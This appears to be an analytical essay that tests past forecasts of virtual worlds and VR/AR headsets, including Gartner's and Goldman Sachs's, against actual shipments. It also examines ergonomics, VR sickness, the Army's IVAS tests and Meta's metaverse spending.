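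That defense holds for only part of the forecast. The first of Gartner's five laws was that "virtual worlds are not games", but the successes were games. The players were also mostly young. NetFamilyNews' *Kids virtual worlds thriving* reports that the research firm KZero counted about 1.4 billion accounts in virtual worlds in mid-2011, of which people over 25 held 42 million, or 3 percent. Gartner's forecast covered internet users of every age and large companies. It was early about children's play but wrong about adults and companies. One anonymous respondent to the Pew and Elon survey did better, expecting 3D gaming to be bigger than ever by 2020 but asking why anyone would do their banking in a 3D world when an ordinary website was easier.

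Gartner's wording was vague enough that people could dispute whether the forecast had failed. It did not specify whether a "second life" required an account, a single visit or regular use. eMarketer's *80% of Internet Users To Get Second Life* (2007) paraphrased it as "an avatar or presence", which could include an abandoned company showroom. Writers Write reported an estimate by the website GigaOm that the forecast meant 50 to 60 million people. The writer Wagner James Au roughly estimated that 70 to 140 million people were active in virtual worlds in mid-2011, so on GigaOm's reading Gartner was right. But even counting only Facebook's users, 80 percent of internet users was 676 million people, nearly five times Au's upper figure.

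The results of a US survey show how much depends on the definition. The figures come from Pew Research Center's *Generations 2010* (2010) and from the full table that MediaPost printed, and predate the deadline by a year:

| What counts as a "second life" | Online adults | Online teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting a virtual world such as Second Life | 4% | 8% |
| Playing any online game | 35% | 78% |
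| Using a social network site | 61% | 73% |

Online games include card games and others that are not 3D worlds, so the middle row is an upper limit if games count as virtual worlds. Even that limit is far below 80 percent for adults. An age group reaches 80 percent only if the term is stretched to cover social networks, which 83 percent of internet users aged 18 to 33 used.

Gartner could have made its forecast testable by predicting that in December 2011, 80 percent of adults who go online each month in ten named countries would spend at least an hour controlling an avatar in a shared 3D world, games included, as measured by a random survey. Strategy Analytics (2008) came closer. It forecast that 22 percent of the world's broadband users, nearly a billion people, would have registered for a virtual world within ten years, and separately that the active share of registered users would rise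 from under 10 percent to 27 percent by 2017. Together, those numbers imply about 270 million active users, a checkable figure.

Gartner's later forecast was better in that it excluded idle accounts. Gartner (2022) predicted that 25 percent of people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse by 2026. But it described the metaverse as a single environment that would eventually replace the separate ones of 2022, so it is unclear whether an hour in Roblox or in Horizon Worlds, the virtual world Meta was then promoting, would count.

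## Goldman Sachs's 2016 forecast for headset sales

In January 2016, the investment bank Goldman Sachs predicted how many VR and AR headsets manufacturers would ship in 2025 and how much buyers would spend on headsets and software. This forecast was much easier to check than Gartner's. Two powerful new headsets, Facebook's Oculus Rift and HTC's Vive, were about to reach consumers at the time.

Next TV's *Virtual Reality's $182 Billion Future* (2016) reported that Heather Bellini, the lead analyst, thought VR and AR could become "the next big computing platform". Goldman Sachs' own publicity, *The Real Deal with Virtual and Augmented Reality* (2016), forecast a total of $80 billion by 2025 and compared this to the market for desktop PCs. The $80 billion included software, so the comparison made the headset market look larger than Goldman forecast. Goldman expected headsets alone to bring in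 $45 billion and valued desktop PC sales at $62 billion.

### How Goldman built the forecast

Goldman Sachs published three scenarios for 2025:

| Scenario | Headsets | Software | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerated uptake | $110 billion | $72 billion | $182 billion |
| Base case | $45 billion | $35 billion | $80 billion |
| Delayed uptake | $15 billion | $8 billion | $23 billion |

The base case assumed that manufacturers would ship 125 million headsets in 2025. Its $45 billion hardware figure works out to an average price of $360 per headset. That figure excludes the computers, tracking systems and controllers that people use with headsets.

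To set the pace of adoption, Goldman plotted its headset shipment forecasts next to shipments of smartphones from 2004 and tablets from 2010, and described its own curves as much slower than either. Manufacturers shipped roughly 700 million smartphones in 2012, the last year on Goldman's smartphone curve. In the base case, headset shipments would reach less than a fifth of that number after about a decade.

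Goldman also suggested that headset prices could fall as those of earlier devices had. By its figures, average prices had fallen by 5.1 percent a year for smartphones, 8.6 percent for LCD televisions and 13.4 percent for tablets. A headset that cost $800 in 2016, about the price of the best ones, would cost about $500 in 2025 at the smartphone rate, $360 at the television rate and $220 at the tablet rate.

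For software, Goldman went through nine uses of VR and AR. For each one it named an existing market that headsets would disrupt, then estimated the number of users and the revenue. Four of the nine are below, with revenue per user worked out from Goldman's figures:

| Use | Market to be disrupted | Users in 2025 | Software revenue | Revenue per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | Video games | 216 million | $11.6 billion | $54 |
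| Live events | Ticket sales | 95 million | $4.1 billion | $43 |
| Healthcare | Patient monitoring | 3.4 million | $5.1 billion | $1,500 |
| Real estate | Agents' commissions | 0.3 million | $2.6 billion | About $8,700 |

The consumer estimates all depended on hundreds of millions of people having headsets, so if headsets sold badly, revenue from games, concerts and films would all fall short. Each estimate looks modest on its own, since a music fan might easily spend $43 a year on virtual concerts, but having nine markets gave less protection against error than it seemed to.

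The professional uses depended less on households. *Goldman Sachs Predicts that Augmented Reality Technology Will be Disruptive*, a summary by the AR trade group AREA, lists five uses as at least partly industrial: healthcare, engineering, real estate, the military and education. Together they made up $14.5 billion, or about 40 percent of the software total.

Other forecasters were at least as optimistic. The research firm Tractica expected people to buy more than 200 million consumer VR headsets by 2020 (Gaudiosi, 2016, *Over 200 Million VR Headsets to be Sold by 2020*). That would have required an average of around 40 million sales a year from 2016 through 2020, well before Goldman's target date.

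### What happened in 2025

Analysts now use the term extended reality (XR) for VR, AR and mixed reality, in which a headset shows the wearer's surroundings through cameras and adds virtual objects. Some also include smart glasses that have a camera and speakers but no display. Those glasses should be counted separately because, without a display, they are not AR.

Advanced Television's *Forecast* (2026) reported the research firm Omdia's shipment forecasts for 2026 and the percentage change from 2025. Those figures imply that manufacturers shipped about 6.3 million headsets in 2025, of which about 5.5 million work on their own and 0.8 million plug into a computer or console. Manufacturers also shipped about 0.8 million pairs of display glasses, which connect to a phone or computer and serve mainly as a private screen.

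IDC, another research firm, counted many more devices but fewer headsets. In *Global XR Shipments Rebound Behind Glasses-First Momentum, IDC Reports*, Llamas and Ubrani (2025) forecast in December 2025 that 14.5 million XR devices would ship that year, up 41.6 percent. They expected shipments of VR and mixed reality headsets to fall by 42.8 percent and those of everything else to grow by 211.2 percent. Together, these figures imply shipments of about 3.9 million headsets and 10.6 million glasses. In *XR Market Grew 44.4% in 2025 as Smart Glasses Redefine the Category*, Ubrani and Llamas (2026) confirmed that glasses without displays made up most of the year's shipments.

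Goldman's 125 million was therefore 20 to 32 times too high, depending on which firm's headset count is right. Adding Omdia's count of display glasses reduces the lower multiple to 18. The firms also disagree about how fast the market shrank, but none of them found growth. Counterpoint Research's *Global XR AR & VR Headsets Model Shipments Tracker* put the fall in VR headset shipments at 28 percent.

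The number of users fell even further short of Goldman's forecast. Omdia estimated sales of 7.7 million headsets in 2023 and 6.9 million in 2024 (Jijiashvili, 2024, *Reality check for VR*). If every headset sold in those two years and in 2025 were still in use, each by a different person, there would be about 21 million users, a tenth of the 216 million people Goldman expected to use VR and AR for games alone. Many of those headsets are surely unused, though some people still use older ones.

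Revenue is harder to estimate. AllMind AI's *Apple, Meta ship significantly fewer VR headsets in 2025*, an automated news summary, put Meta's (formerly Facebook's) 2024 Quest headset revenue at about $2.9 billion on 5.6 million units. That is about $520 each, which seems high, since the cheapest Quest cost $300 in late 2024. At $520, the 3.9 to 6.3 million headsets of 2025 would have brought in $2.0 to $3.3 billion. Apple's Vision Pro sold for around $3,600, but in such small numbers that it would add a few hundred million dollars at most.

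Headset revenue was probably between $2 billion and $3.5 billion, compared with $45 billion in Goldman's base case and $15 billion in its delayed case. Even the delayed case, Goldman's most pessimistic scenario, was more than four times too high. Including smart glasses would not bring revenue up to $15 billion, because IDC's 14.5 million devices would have had to sell for over $1,000 each, and Meta's popular Ray-Ban glasses started at about $300. For headsets and software together to reach the delayed case's $23 billion, software would have had to bring in about $20 billion, more than half the software revenue Goldman expected in a scenario with at least 20 times as many new headsets each year.

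All three scenarios assumed that headsets would become a major consumer product, even though the highest total was eight times the lowest. Goldman valued the games console market at $14 billion, so even in its delayed case headsets would have brought in more than consoles.

High prices do not explain the miss. Meta sold the Quest 3S from about $300 during 2025, less than the $360 average Goldman had assumed, while its headset division was losing billions of dollars a year. Quest shipments still fell by 42.3 percent that year, according to Ubrani and Llamas, who blamed supply problems as well as weak demand outside core gamers. The launch of the Quest 3S in late 2024 had also brought forward some sales from 2025. The supply problems and earlier sales are good reasons not to read too much into one year's fall, but they can't account for a shortfall of more than 100 million headsets.

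### The surge that keeps moving

Forecasts from the same period started to slip almost at once. At a Goldman event on VR and AR in June 2016, John Riccitiello, chief executive of the game software company Unity, discussed predictions that 10 million VR units would sell that year. He thought 2017 was more likely and said that a lack of content was holding VR back (Fortune, 2016). This is the network-effect explanation, and Unity had an interest in promoting it because it sells tools for making content.

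Digi-Capital, a firm that advises on mergers, had also forecast VR revenue for 2016. Headsets and software brought in $2.7 billion, 29 percent less than the firm predicted, according to Griffith's *Will This Be the Year That VR Finally Goes Mainstream?* (2017). That implies an original forecast of about $3.8 billion. The firm then cut its VR forecast to $25 billion by 2021. It expected another $83 billion from AR, which included phone games such as *Pokémon Go*.

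Shipping delays and cancelled orders had hurt the Rift and the Vive in their first year. This was a reasonable excuse for the 29 percent, since some of the missing sales could have been late. But revenue would have had to grow by 56 percent a year for five years to meet even the reduced forecast. According to IDC (2025), annual shipments of AR and VR headsets peaked at 11.2 million in 2021, when the pandemic kept people at home. For revenue to reach Digi-Capital's $25 billion, people would have had to spend over $2,200 on VR hardware and software for every headset shipped that year. Meta's Quest 2, the best-selling headset at the time, cost about $300.

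More recent forecasts show the same pattern more clearly. In June 2025, IDC expected the market to shrink by 12 percent that year, jump by 87 percent in 2026, and grow by an average of 38.6 percent a year from 2025 to 2029. After the second quarter of 2026, IDC's *Display Glasses Carry the Market as Headset Demand Cools* forecast growth of only 9.5 percent for 2026. It moved the jump to 2027, at 78.6 percent, and forecast average growth of 38.4 percent a year from 2026 to 2030.

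If 2025 shipments are set at 100, the earlier forecast puts 2026 at 187. The later forecast puts 2026 at about 110 and 2027 at 196, which is nearly the same curve moved one year later.

In December 2024, Omdia's Jijiashvili expected headset sales to fall in 2025 and recover in 2026. By June 2026, Omdia expected sales of standalone headsets to keep falling until 2028. It said the recovery depended on Apple releasing a cheaper Vision Pro around that year, and that growth was uncertain without it.

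Meanwhile, the products behind the growth had changed. IDC now expects glasses with displays to make up just over half of the market in 2026 and 57 percent in 2030. Glasses are growing quickly, so the new forecast may turn out to be more accurate than the old ones. But IDC also expects mixed reality headsets to fall by 27.2 percent in 2026 and then grow by an average of 34.7 percent a year.

Each delay had a plausible cause, such as a late product or expensive memory chips. But in the Bass model, weak early sales could mean either that adoption is slow to start or that the market ceiling, m, is low, and a forecaster who treats every miss as a delay never considers a lower ceiling. One way to avoid this is to say in advance what result would lower the estimated ceiling. An analyst in 2016 could have promised to halve the long-run estimate if fewer than half of buyers still used their headsets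 after a year, whatever the reason for the slow sales.

A forecast can come true late, as Eric Jackson's did for smartphones, but smartphone sales were growing in the meantime. The combined market for headsets and display glasses, by contrast, had shrunk for four years in a row by 2025, according to Omdia data in ICTbusiness' *XR Headwear Shipments Fell 39 Percent in 1H26*.

### Smartphones, consoles and 3D television

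Goldman's choice of smartphones and tablets as a reference class hurt its forecast more than any of its later assumptions. It measured the adoption of smartphones as a share of all mobile phones shipped, and of tablets as a share of tablets and notebook computers combined. Its charts labeled the first 15 percent as innovators and early adopters, the next 68 percent as the majority and the last 16 percent as laggards, much as Rogers had divided the adopters of an innovation.

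Those percentages only make sense when the size of the whole market is known, as it was for smartphones. If people buy 1.5 billion phones a year and smartphones go from 10 percent of them to 50 percent, smartphone sales rise from 150 million to 750 million without any new phone owners. The buyers were going to replace their phones anyway, and only had to pay extra for a better one that they would carry the same way.

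People who bought headsets kept their phones, computers and televisions, and had to find money, space and time for another device. Because headsets did not replace an existing product, Goldman had no total of existing sales from which to calculate a share. Assuming slower adoption than smartphones did not solve this, because the speed of adoption does not determine how many headsets will eventually sell.

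Tablets are a better argument for Goldman's approach. Many people bought one in addition to a phone and a computer, and manufacturers were shipping more than 200 million a year within four years of the iPad's launch. But tablets could run phone apps from the start, and people could use them on the sofa while watching television or talking to someone. Tablet shipments had also started to fall by 2015, which was a warning that people may not replace an extra device often.

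Games consoles were a better comparison, and Goldman had the figures for them. It expected video games to be the first consumer market for headsets and the largest source of software revenue. The Rift and the Vive needed a gaming PC, and Sony's headset needed a PlayStation. It would have been natural to start from the $14 billion console market and estimate what share of that amount players would also spend on headsets. A fifth would have been $2.8 billion, close to the actual figure. Forecasters in 2016 had no reason to choose a fifth in particular, but even a guess of half, or $7 billion, would have been only two to three and a half times too high, compared with 13 to 22 times for Goldman's base case.

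Deloitte did start from gamers. It predicted sales of about 2.5 million headsets in 2016, worth $700 million, mostly to a base of tens of millions of keen players, and expected other uses in the longer term. Its smaller number doesn't prove that it had the better method, because predicting one year ahead is much easier than predicting nine. But it identified the right customers, and a decade later Ubrani and Llamas still found demand for headsets concentrated in gaming.

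Some sceptics compared VR to 3D television, as Next TV noted at the time. Manufacturers had put 3D into millions of television sets around 2010, but viewers rarely wore the glasses, and the feature was disappearing by 2016. Bellini dismissed the comparison, arguing that VR and AR would lead to new kinds of devices that people controlled with their heads and hands. This was a real difference, but it did not show that people would want to use computers that way. A year later, Griffith compared VR to 3D printers, which enthusiasts had expected in every home although most homes had no need for one.

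A market-size forecast based on 3D television would have been too pessimistic, because it would have implied that headsets would nearly disappear by 2025. The comparison was more useful as a warning about demand. Many people enjoyed a demonstration of 3D television but watched ordinary television at home, so forecasters should have asked how often owners of early headsets used them.

A forecaster in 2016 could not know which comparison would prove right, but could have given each one a probability. Suppose they had given a 10 percent chance to Goldman's base case of $45 billion, a 60 percent chance to a gaming accessory worth $5 billion a year, and a 30 percent chance to a failure like 3D television, worth roughly nothing. The most likely result is then $5 billion, and the weighted average is $7.5 billion. The unlikely $45 billion case contributes $4.5 billion of that average. Goldman was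 wrong to present that case as its base case, though investors had good reason to care about it, because a small chance of owning part of the next smartphone is valuable.

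## Forecasts of headset hardware, and the problem of comfort

Goldman Sachs forecast how many headsets people would buy. At about the same time, Michael Abrash, chief scientist at Facebook's Oculus, and Jesse Schell, who ran a game studio and taught at Carnegie Mellon University, made detailed predictions, many of them about what headsets would be able to do. If headsets improved roughly on schedule and people still used them little, poor hardware is a weaker explanation for why sales fell short of forecasts.

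### Abrash's predictions for 2021

The best headsets of 2016 showed a view about 100 degrees wide, at about 15 pixels per degree. That October, according to Road to VR's *Oculus Chief Scientist Predicts the Next 5 Years of VR Technology*, Abrash predicted that within five years the best headsets would show 140 degrees at 30 pixels per degree, on screens of about 4000 by 4000 pixels for each eye. Thirty pixels per degree is about half of what normal eyesight can resolve. Abrash also expected headsets to become lighter, lose their cables, track bare hands, and let the eyes refocus between near and far objects, instead of fixing the focus at about two meters as headsets did in 2016.

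The plan depended on eye tracking. Only the fovea, a small patch at the center of the retina, sees fine detail. A headset that tracks where the wearer is looking can draw that part of the scene sharply and the rest roughly, a method called foveated rendering. Without it, the headset Abrash forecast for 2021 would have had to draw about twelve times as many pixels a second as a 2016 one. UploadVR's *4K Headsets, 'Perfect' Eye-Tracking, and 'Augmented VR'* quotes Abrash calling eye tracking the "single greatest risk factor" in the forecast.

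Abrash reviewed the predictions in 2018 and judged them "pretty much on track" but about a year late, according to Road to VR's *Oculus Chief Scientist Dives Deep Into the Near Future*. He was most confident about displays, where he thought he had been too cautious. Oculus had already built Half Dome, a prototype with a 140-degree view and variable focus. He said Half Dome had met two of his three display predictions "three years early", according to UploadVR's *Mixing Realities, True Haptics And Photorealistic Humans*, and that the third, the sharper screen, would be straightforward.

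The table compares the forecast with headsets people could buy. Most of the recent specifications come from *Meta VR Glasses Officially Announced, Shipping Spring 2027 For $1300* (Heaney, 2026).

| Forecast for 2021 | Oculus and Meta headsets | Other companies' headsets |
|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | Quest Pro, 2022 | HTC, 2019, mainly for businesses |
| 30 pixels per degree | Due in 2027 (37); Quest 3 has 25 | Varjo, 2019, at the center of the view only |
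| 4000 × 4000 pixels per eye | Not yet; 2412 × 2288 due in 2027 | Samsung, 2025, nearly (3552 × 3840) |
| 140-degree view | Not yet; Quest 3 has 110 | Pimax, around 2019, in a bulky headset |
| Variable focus | Not yet | None from a large manufacturer |

Abrash predicted the other features well. The first Quest, released in 2019, needed neither a cable nor a computer, and it gained hand tracking that December. Eye tracking, the riskiest prediction, reached Meta's customers in 2022, the year he gave in his review.

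Abrash's least accurate forecasts were about displays, where he had been most confident. A headset that works in a demonstration may still be too heavy, hot or expensive to sell as a product. In 2018, pancake lenses, which fold the path of the light into a small space, were an old idea just becoming practical. Abrash explained that year that they could give a very wide view or a compact headset, but "not both at the same time". Manufacturers mostly chose compact headsets.

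### Schell's forty predictions

Schell first presented his predictions at the end of 2015 and revised some in March 2016. heise's *Ten Years of Virtual Reality* lists all forty and scores many of them.

The sales forecasts failed badly. Schell expected mobile headsets, mostly cheap holders for a smartphone, to sell a billion units by 2022. The number follows from three of his other predictions: companies would sell eight million gaming headsets by the end of 2017, there would be four mobile headsets for every gaming headset, and sales would double every year until the market was full. The first two give 32 million mobile headsets by the end of 2017. If sales had doubled every year from 2016, the total would have reached about 670 million by the end of 2021 and passed a billion during 2022.

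In 2019, Samsung and Google gave up on headsets that hold a phone. Matthew Ball, an investor who writes about technology, estimated in *Why VR/AR Gets Farther Away as It Comes Into Focus* (2023) that companies had shipped fewer than 45 million VR headsets of all kinds since 2016. Schell's forecast was therefore more than 20 times too high, about as far off as Goldman's forecast for 2025 would be.

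His predictions about the hardware were much better. He expected standalone headsets, which need no phone or computer, to bring in most VR revenue by 2022, and according to heise this happened in 2020, when the Quest 2 came out. He thought foveated rendering would be useful by 2025, and Sony included it in the PlayStation VR2 in 2023. He also expected wired headsets to disappear by 2025, which was nearly right, although Apple and Samsung have brought back a cable to connect an external battery.

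Correctly forecasting the share of standalone headsets did not help predict the number of buyers, because a forecast of share can be accurate even in a tiny market. Schell believed gamers were bored and wanted something new. After a decade, VR still brought in less than one percent of the games industry's revenue, and heise thought the industry had badly underestimated people's reluctance to wear something heavy on their faces and move around while playing.

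### Weight, heat and pixels

A games console sits on a shelf, plugs into the wall, uses a television as its screen and is cooled by large fans. A standalone headset has to fit a screen for each eye, a processor, a battery, speakers, motion sensors and several cameras on the wearer's head. Ball put the tolerable weight at roughly 300 to 700 grams, depending on the wearer and the length of use. The PlayStation 5 weighs nearly ten times as much as a 500-gram headset.

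The headset also has to draw more pixels, because its screens are so close to the eyes that each pixel looks large. Ball gave 8K resolution at 120 frames a second as a common minimum, which he thought would spare many users from nausea. The usual target for consoles is 4K at 60 frames a second. A 4K picture has about 8.3 million pixels (3840 × 2160), so a console running at that target draws about 0.5 billion pixels a second. An 8K picture has about 33.2 million pixels (7680 × 4320), so a headset running at 120 frames a second has to draw about 4 billion, eight times as many.

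A standalone headset has to run on far less power than a games console. A Quest 3 battery stores about 19 watt-hours and lasts a little over two hours, so the whole headset runs on about 9 watts, while a PlayStation 5 can draw around 200. A bigger battery would add weight, and a faster chip would drain the battery sooner and warm the wearer's face.

Foveated rendering closes much of the gap. Suppose a headset draws a tenth of the 8K picture in full detail and the rest at 4K detail, with a quarter of the pixels. The load falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25, or about a third of the full 8K load, which is still 2.6 times what the console draws. If the outer part needs only 2K detail, with a sixteenth of the pixels, the load is about 1.25 times the console's. These figures cover only pixels, and the headset must also track the head, eyes, hands and room, which leaves less power for everything that happens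 in the game.

Manufacturers have therefore had to trade one improvement against another. By Ball's figures, the Quest 2 of 2020 had four times the resolution of the 2016 Oculus Rift but the same weight, about 500 grams. The Quest Pro of 2022 added eye tracking and a sharper screen, but it weighed 700 grams, ran for two hours instead of three and cost $1,500.

### How many people feel sick

Sickness has fallen since the 1990s, when display lag was long enough to make most people feel sick, but it has not gone away. *Factors Associated With Virtual Reality Sickness in Head-Mounted Displays* (Saredakis, Szpak and colleagues, 2020) combined 55 papers covering 3,016 people. In the 46 experiments that reported a figure, an average of 15.6 percent of participants dropped out because of sickness. Games produced the highest scores on the standard symptom questionnaire. In one roller-coaster simulation,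 nearly 67 percent of participants could not finish 14 minutes.

The review covers papers published up to October 2018, so it mostly reflects older headsets, and some of the experiments were designed to make people sick. More recent studies still find that discomfort is common. In *Virtual Reality experiments in the field*, 13 of 53 people reported symptoms after a public-speaking task and a nature scene, neither of them demanding. In *Feasibility of virtual reality-based simulation for neonatal resuscitation training*, 28.6 percent of trainees reported discomfort, compared with 40.5 percent in an earlier American group. *The Impact of Virtual Reality Content Characteristics on Cybersickness* puts the share of users affected at 40 to 70 percent, though it notes that better screens and tracking have reduced symptoms.

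These percentages are not directly comparable, because one study may count a moment's dizziness and another only nausea. Laboratory volunteers may also differ from people who buy headsets. *Beyond the Lab* (2026) tested for such a difference by running a standard sickness experiment remotely with 263 people who used their own headsets. Symptoms built up over time in the same pattern as in the laboratory, and people who expected to feel sick or were prone to it had worse symptoms.

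Even so, sickness alone cannot account for how few people use VR. If the worst estimate is right and 70 percent of people feel some symptoms, 30 percent feel none. But only 2.13 percent of users of Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, had a VR headset in December 2024, according to UploadVR's *SteamVR Saw Near-Record Usage In December*. Steam users are gamers with computers, so they should be among the most likely buyers.

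Sickness matters more when people need to use VR together. If each of eight colleagues independently has a one-in-four chance of feeling ill during a meeting, the chance that none of them does is about 10 percent. So a firm could reasonably stick to video calls even if most of its staff liked headsets.

### Session length

Most people take the headset off long before its battery runs out. Road to VR's *Valve* reports that VR sessions on Steam averaged 32 minutes in 2020, 30 percent longer than the year before. Meta advises developers to design for sessions of 20 to 40 minutes because of "current form factor limitations" on how long people can keep a headset on, according to UploadVR's *Meta Explains Why The Ideal VR Session Is 20-40 Minutes*. Meta's *Building Content to Optimize User Time* presents the shooting game *Population: ONE* as a model because a round takes 10 to 15 minutes and players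 can fit several into a session.

Meta advises against long sessions even though it would benefit from them, which is good evidence that wearers tire. Short sessions alone are not proof of discomfort, since people also play phone games for a few minutes at a time.

Office work requires much longer sessions. In *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week* (Biener, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2022), 16 people did their normal jobs for five eight-hour days in a Quest 2 and five at an ordinary desk. Two participants dropped out on the first day in VR with migraine, nausea or anxiety. People rated their workload about 35 percent higher in VR than at the desk, their frustration 42 percent higher and their eye strain 48 percent higher, and felt 16 percent less productive. Eye fatigue eased faster over the week in VR than at the desk, so people were partly adapting.

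The researchers deliberately gave the headset no advantage. Participants saw a virtual copy of the same screen and typed on the same keyboard, so the study measured VR's drawbacks without any benefit that might outweigh them. Biener and colleagues describe an earlier eight-hour study of 27 people that found no significant difference in nausea or eye strain between virtual and real offices, but participants had more trouble focusing in VR and more discomfort from the headset's weight and shape. Weight can therefore be a problem even for people who do not feel sick.

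### The US Army's tests of Microsoft's headset

Soldiers tested an AR headset under much harsher conditions. The Army planned to spend up to $21.9 billion over ten years on the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), which Microsoft based on its HoloLens headset. IVAS was meant to give soldiers night vision, maps and targeting information on a see-through display.

A widely repeated figure from the tests is wrong. Ball wrote that the military had found that 80 percent of the headsets led to impairments such as headaches, eyestrain and nausea. The figure comes from a Bloomberg report, carried by Stars and Stripes (2022), on a summary of a restricted document. According to that report, more than 80 percent of the soldiers *who felt discomfort* had symptoms in under three hours. If 60 percent of the soldiers had felt discomfort, for example, 80 percent of those would be 48 percent of the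 total. The Army's acquisition chief also thought the finding on physical impairment was overstated.

The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, wrote in *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)* that a majority of soldiers reported at least one symptom, such as dizziness, eyestrain, headaches, nausea or neck strain. An infantry company carried out two 72-hour missions with the headset and one with its existing equipment, and did better with the existing equipment. On one firing range, soldiers using the headset hit fewer targets and took longer to engage them.

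The soldiers also complained of poor night vision, limited side vision, unreliable equipment and trouble telling friend from foe. Discomfort was only part of the problem, and a comfortable headset would still have failed if it made soldiers worse shots. The Army had already moved the computer and batteries from the head to the body, but that did not make the headset acceptable.

The Army planned an improved version with a new shape but never ran its main test. Microsoft handed the contract to the defense company Anduril in April 2025, and the Army stopped testing, producing and fielding IVAS that month, according to a later DOT&E report of the same title. The Army is now pursuing a replacement.

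### Better headsets, modest use

If the ergonomic explanation is right, more comfortable headsets should first lengthen sessions and keep more owners using them, then raise sales. Between 2016 and 2025, headsets became sharper and smoother, and they no longer needed a cable or a gaming PC, which made them much cheaper to own. Use rose, but not by much. Ball thought VR probably had only a few million monthly users in early 2023, although Meta had sold more than 20 million Quest 2s since late 2020.

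Meta's more recent statements are more encouraging. Monthly headset use rose 30 percent in 2024, and the Quest 3 kept more of its users than earlier models, according to UploadVR's *Meta* (2025). UploadVR also reported that a Meta executive later told developers the platform had more unique users in 2025 than in any previous year. We would expect better retention if the ergonomic explanation is right. But Meta did not give user numbers, and a 30 percent rise from 5 million users, for example, would add only 1.5 million. Headset shipments fell in 2025 despite the record number of users.

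Ball suspected that the hardware was only part of the trouble. People will play games with crude graphics if the games are fun, as *Wii Sports* showed, and better graphics have never turned non-players into players. He reported that as many as 90 percent of regular users of VRChat and Rec Room, social worlds that work with or without a headset, were thought to use ordinary screens. Many of them presumably don't own a headset and might use one if they did, but the worlds are popular without one, which leaves the headset with less to offer.

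The best defense of the ergonomic explanation is that it hasn't been properly tested, because popular headsets never became much lighter. The Rift, the Quest 2 and the Quest 3 all weighed about 500 grams. If people will wear a headset for hours only when it weighs less than, say, 150 grams, we should expect sharper screens at 500 grams to have little effect and growth to be slow. Ball gave about 150 grams as the limit for AR glasses that people wear all day. Bigscreen, a small American company, has sold a 127-gram VR headset since 2023, but it costs about $1,000 and needs a gaming PC, so it isn't a fair test of whether most households would use a light headset.

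This reply is reasonable but easy to abuse, because anyone can explain away a disappointing product by raising the threshold. Ball's minimum for a VR breakthrough was an 8K screen at 120 frames a second, a dozen cameras, a weight under 500 grams and a price below $1,000 or even $500. A product could meet three of those conditions and fail without disproving the theory. As with sales forecasts, the forecaster has to name the threshold in advance.

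### What Meta's 100-gram glasses could show

In September 2026 Meta announced the Meta VR Glasses, due in spring 2027 for $1,300. They weigh about 100 grams, a fifth of the weight of a Quest 3, according to *Meta's new featherweight VR Glasses take a swing at Apple Vision Pro* (Mehta, 2026). Meta cut the weight by moving the processor and battery into a pack that sits in the wearer's pocket and connects to the glasses by cable. Abrash had suggested the same split in 2018, though he hoped the link could be wireless.

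Road to VR's *Meta Orion Interview Dives Deep Into Details* reported that Meta had already named 100 grams as the point at which a device starts to feel like glasses instead of goggles. The threshold was for Orion, an AR prototype that weighed 98 grams and reportedly cost $10,000 to make. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the same limit when he showed Orion in 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Meta now advertises its VR version as glasses "you can comfortably wear for hours" (Meta, 2026). Reviewers have been enthusiastic too. In *I Think Meta's $1,299 VR Glasses Just Solved The Form Factor*, Jewiss (2026) hoped to get through a film without having to rest a sore forehead.

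The glasses' low weight came with a smaller field of view. It is 70 degrees wide and 66 high, less than half the area of the Quest 3's, which is about 110 by 96. Heaney expected the glasses to feel far less immersive than a Quest when the wearer blocks out the room, and Meta is promoting them for films, live sport and work. They also cost more than twice as much as a Quest 3.

With so many changes at once, sales will be a poor measure of comfort. They could be weak because of the price, or strong because people want a portable cinema and have no interest in virtual worlds. The time owners spend wearing the glasses would be a much better measure. The glasses run the same operating system and apps as the Quest 3, so Meta could compare how long people who own both wear each one. Because the same software is available on both, network effects could explain little of any difference.

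If weight is what ends sessions after half an hour, owners should wear the glasses for at least the length of a film, and should still be doing so a year later. If their sessions get longer but their monthly hours don't rise, discomfort was shortening sessions but wasn't the reason people stayed away. If many owners stop using the glasses within months, that would be strong evidence against the idea that discomfort is what keeps people away, since people who pay $1,300 are likely to be keen. The narrow field of view would partly explain low use for games, but less so for films.

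The glasses cannot be used to test whether people would wear a headset all day, because the battery lasts up to three hours when playing high-resolution video, according to *Meta、約100gの「Meta VR Glasses」を発表 2027年春発売、日本価格は未定* (2026), from the Japanese technology site 男子ハック. Low weight also does not resolve the conflict between eyes and inner ear, so games with a lot of movement could still make people sick. Films and virtual monitors involve little of that movement, so if owners stop using the glasses even for those, weight is unlikely to be the reason.

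## Meta's bet on the metaverse, 2021 to 2026

Facebook bought Oculus for $2 billion in 2014 and has since spent far more trying to make VR a mass product. Besides improving the hardware, Mark Zuckerberg wanted to give new headset owners people to meet and things to do, which they usually lack. In October 2021 he renamed the company Meta, after the metaverse. Reality Labs, the division responsible, has lost about $90 billion since the start of that year. If spending could start a 3D internet, Meta had a better chance of doing it than any other company.

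### Zuckerberg's predictions

In 2014 Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook would have to sell 50 million to 100 million headsets before VR became a "meaningful thing as a computing platform", according to Fortune (2017). Facebook sold an estimated 355,000 Oculus headsets in 2016.

In an internal email of June 2015, *VR / AR strategy and One*, Zuckerberg predicted that VR and AR would be "the next major computing platform after mobile in about 10 years". He thought that AR could become even more common than phones, because people could leave it on all the time, and that phones and televisions would turn into cheap apps. The email is among the documents in the US government's antitrust case against Meta.

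Most of the email is about why Facebook needed this to happen. Apple and Google controlled the phones on which people used Facebook, and Zuckerberg wanted a platform of his own as soon as possible. The ten-year date was therefore partly a plan, and he proposed spending billions on Unity, the game software company, to speed things up. He also wrote that a platform without popular apps might leave Facebook worse off than before, and admitted that Facebook had "no social app effort yet". He wrote much less about why people would buy the product, saying only that it would feel natural and save them the price of a phone or a television.

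That September, he publicly called VR "the next great tech platform" but warned that it would grow slowly, Fortune (2015) reported. The ten years ended in June 2025. Manufacturers shipped a few million headsets that year, against more than a billion smartphones, so the prediction failed.

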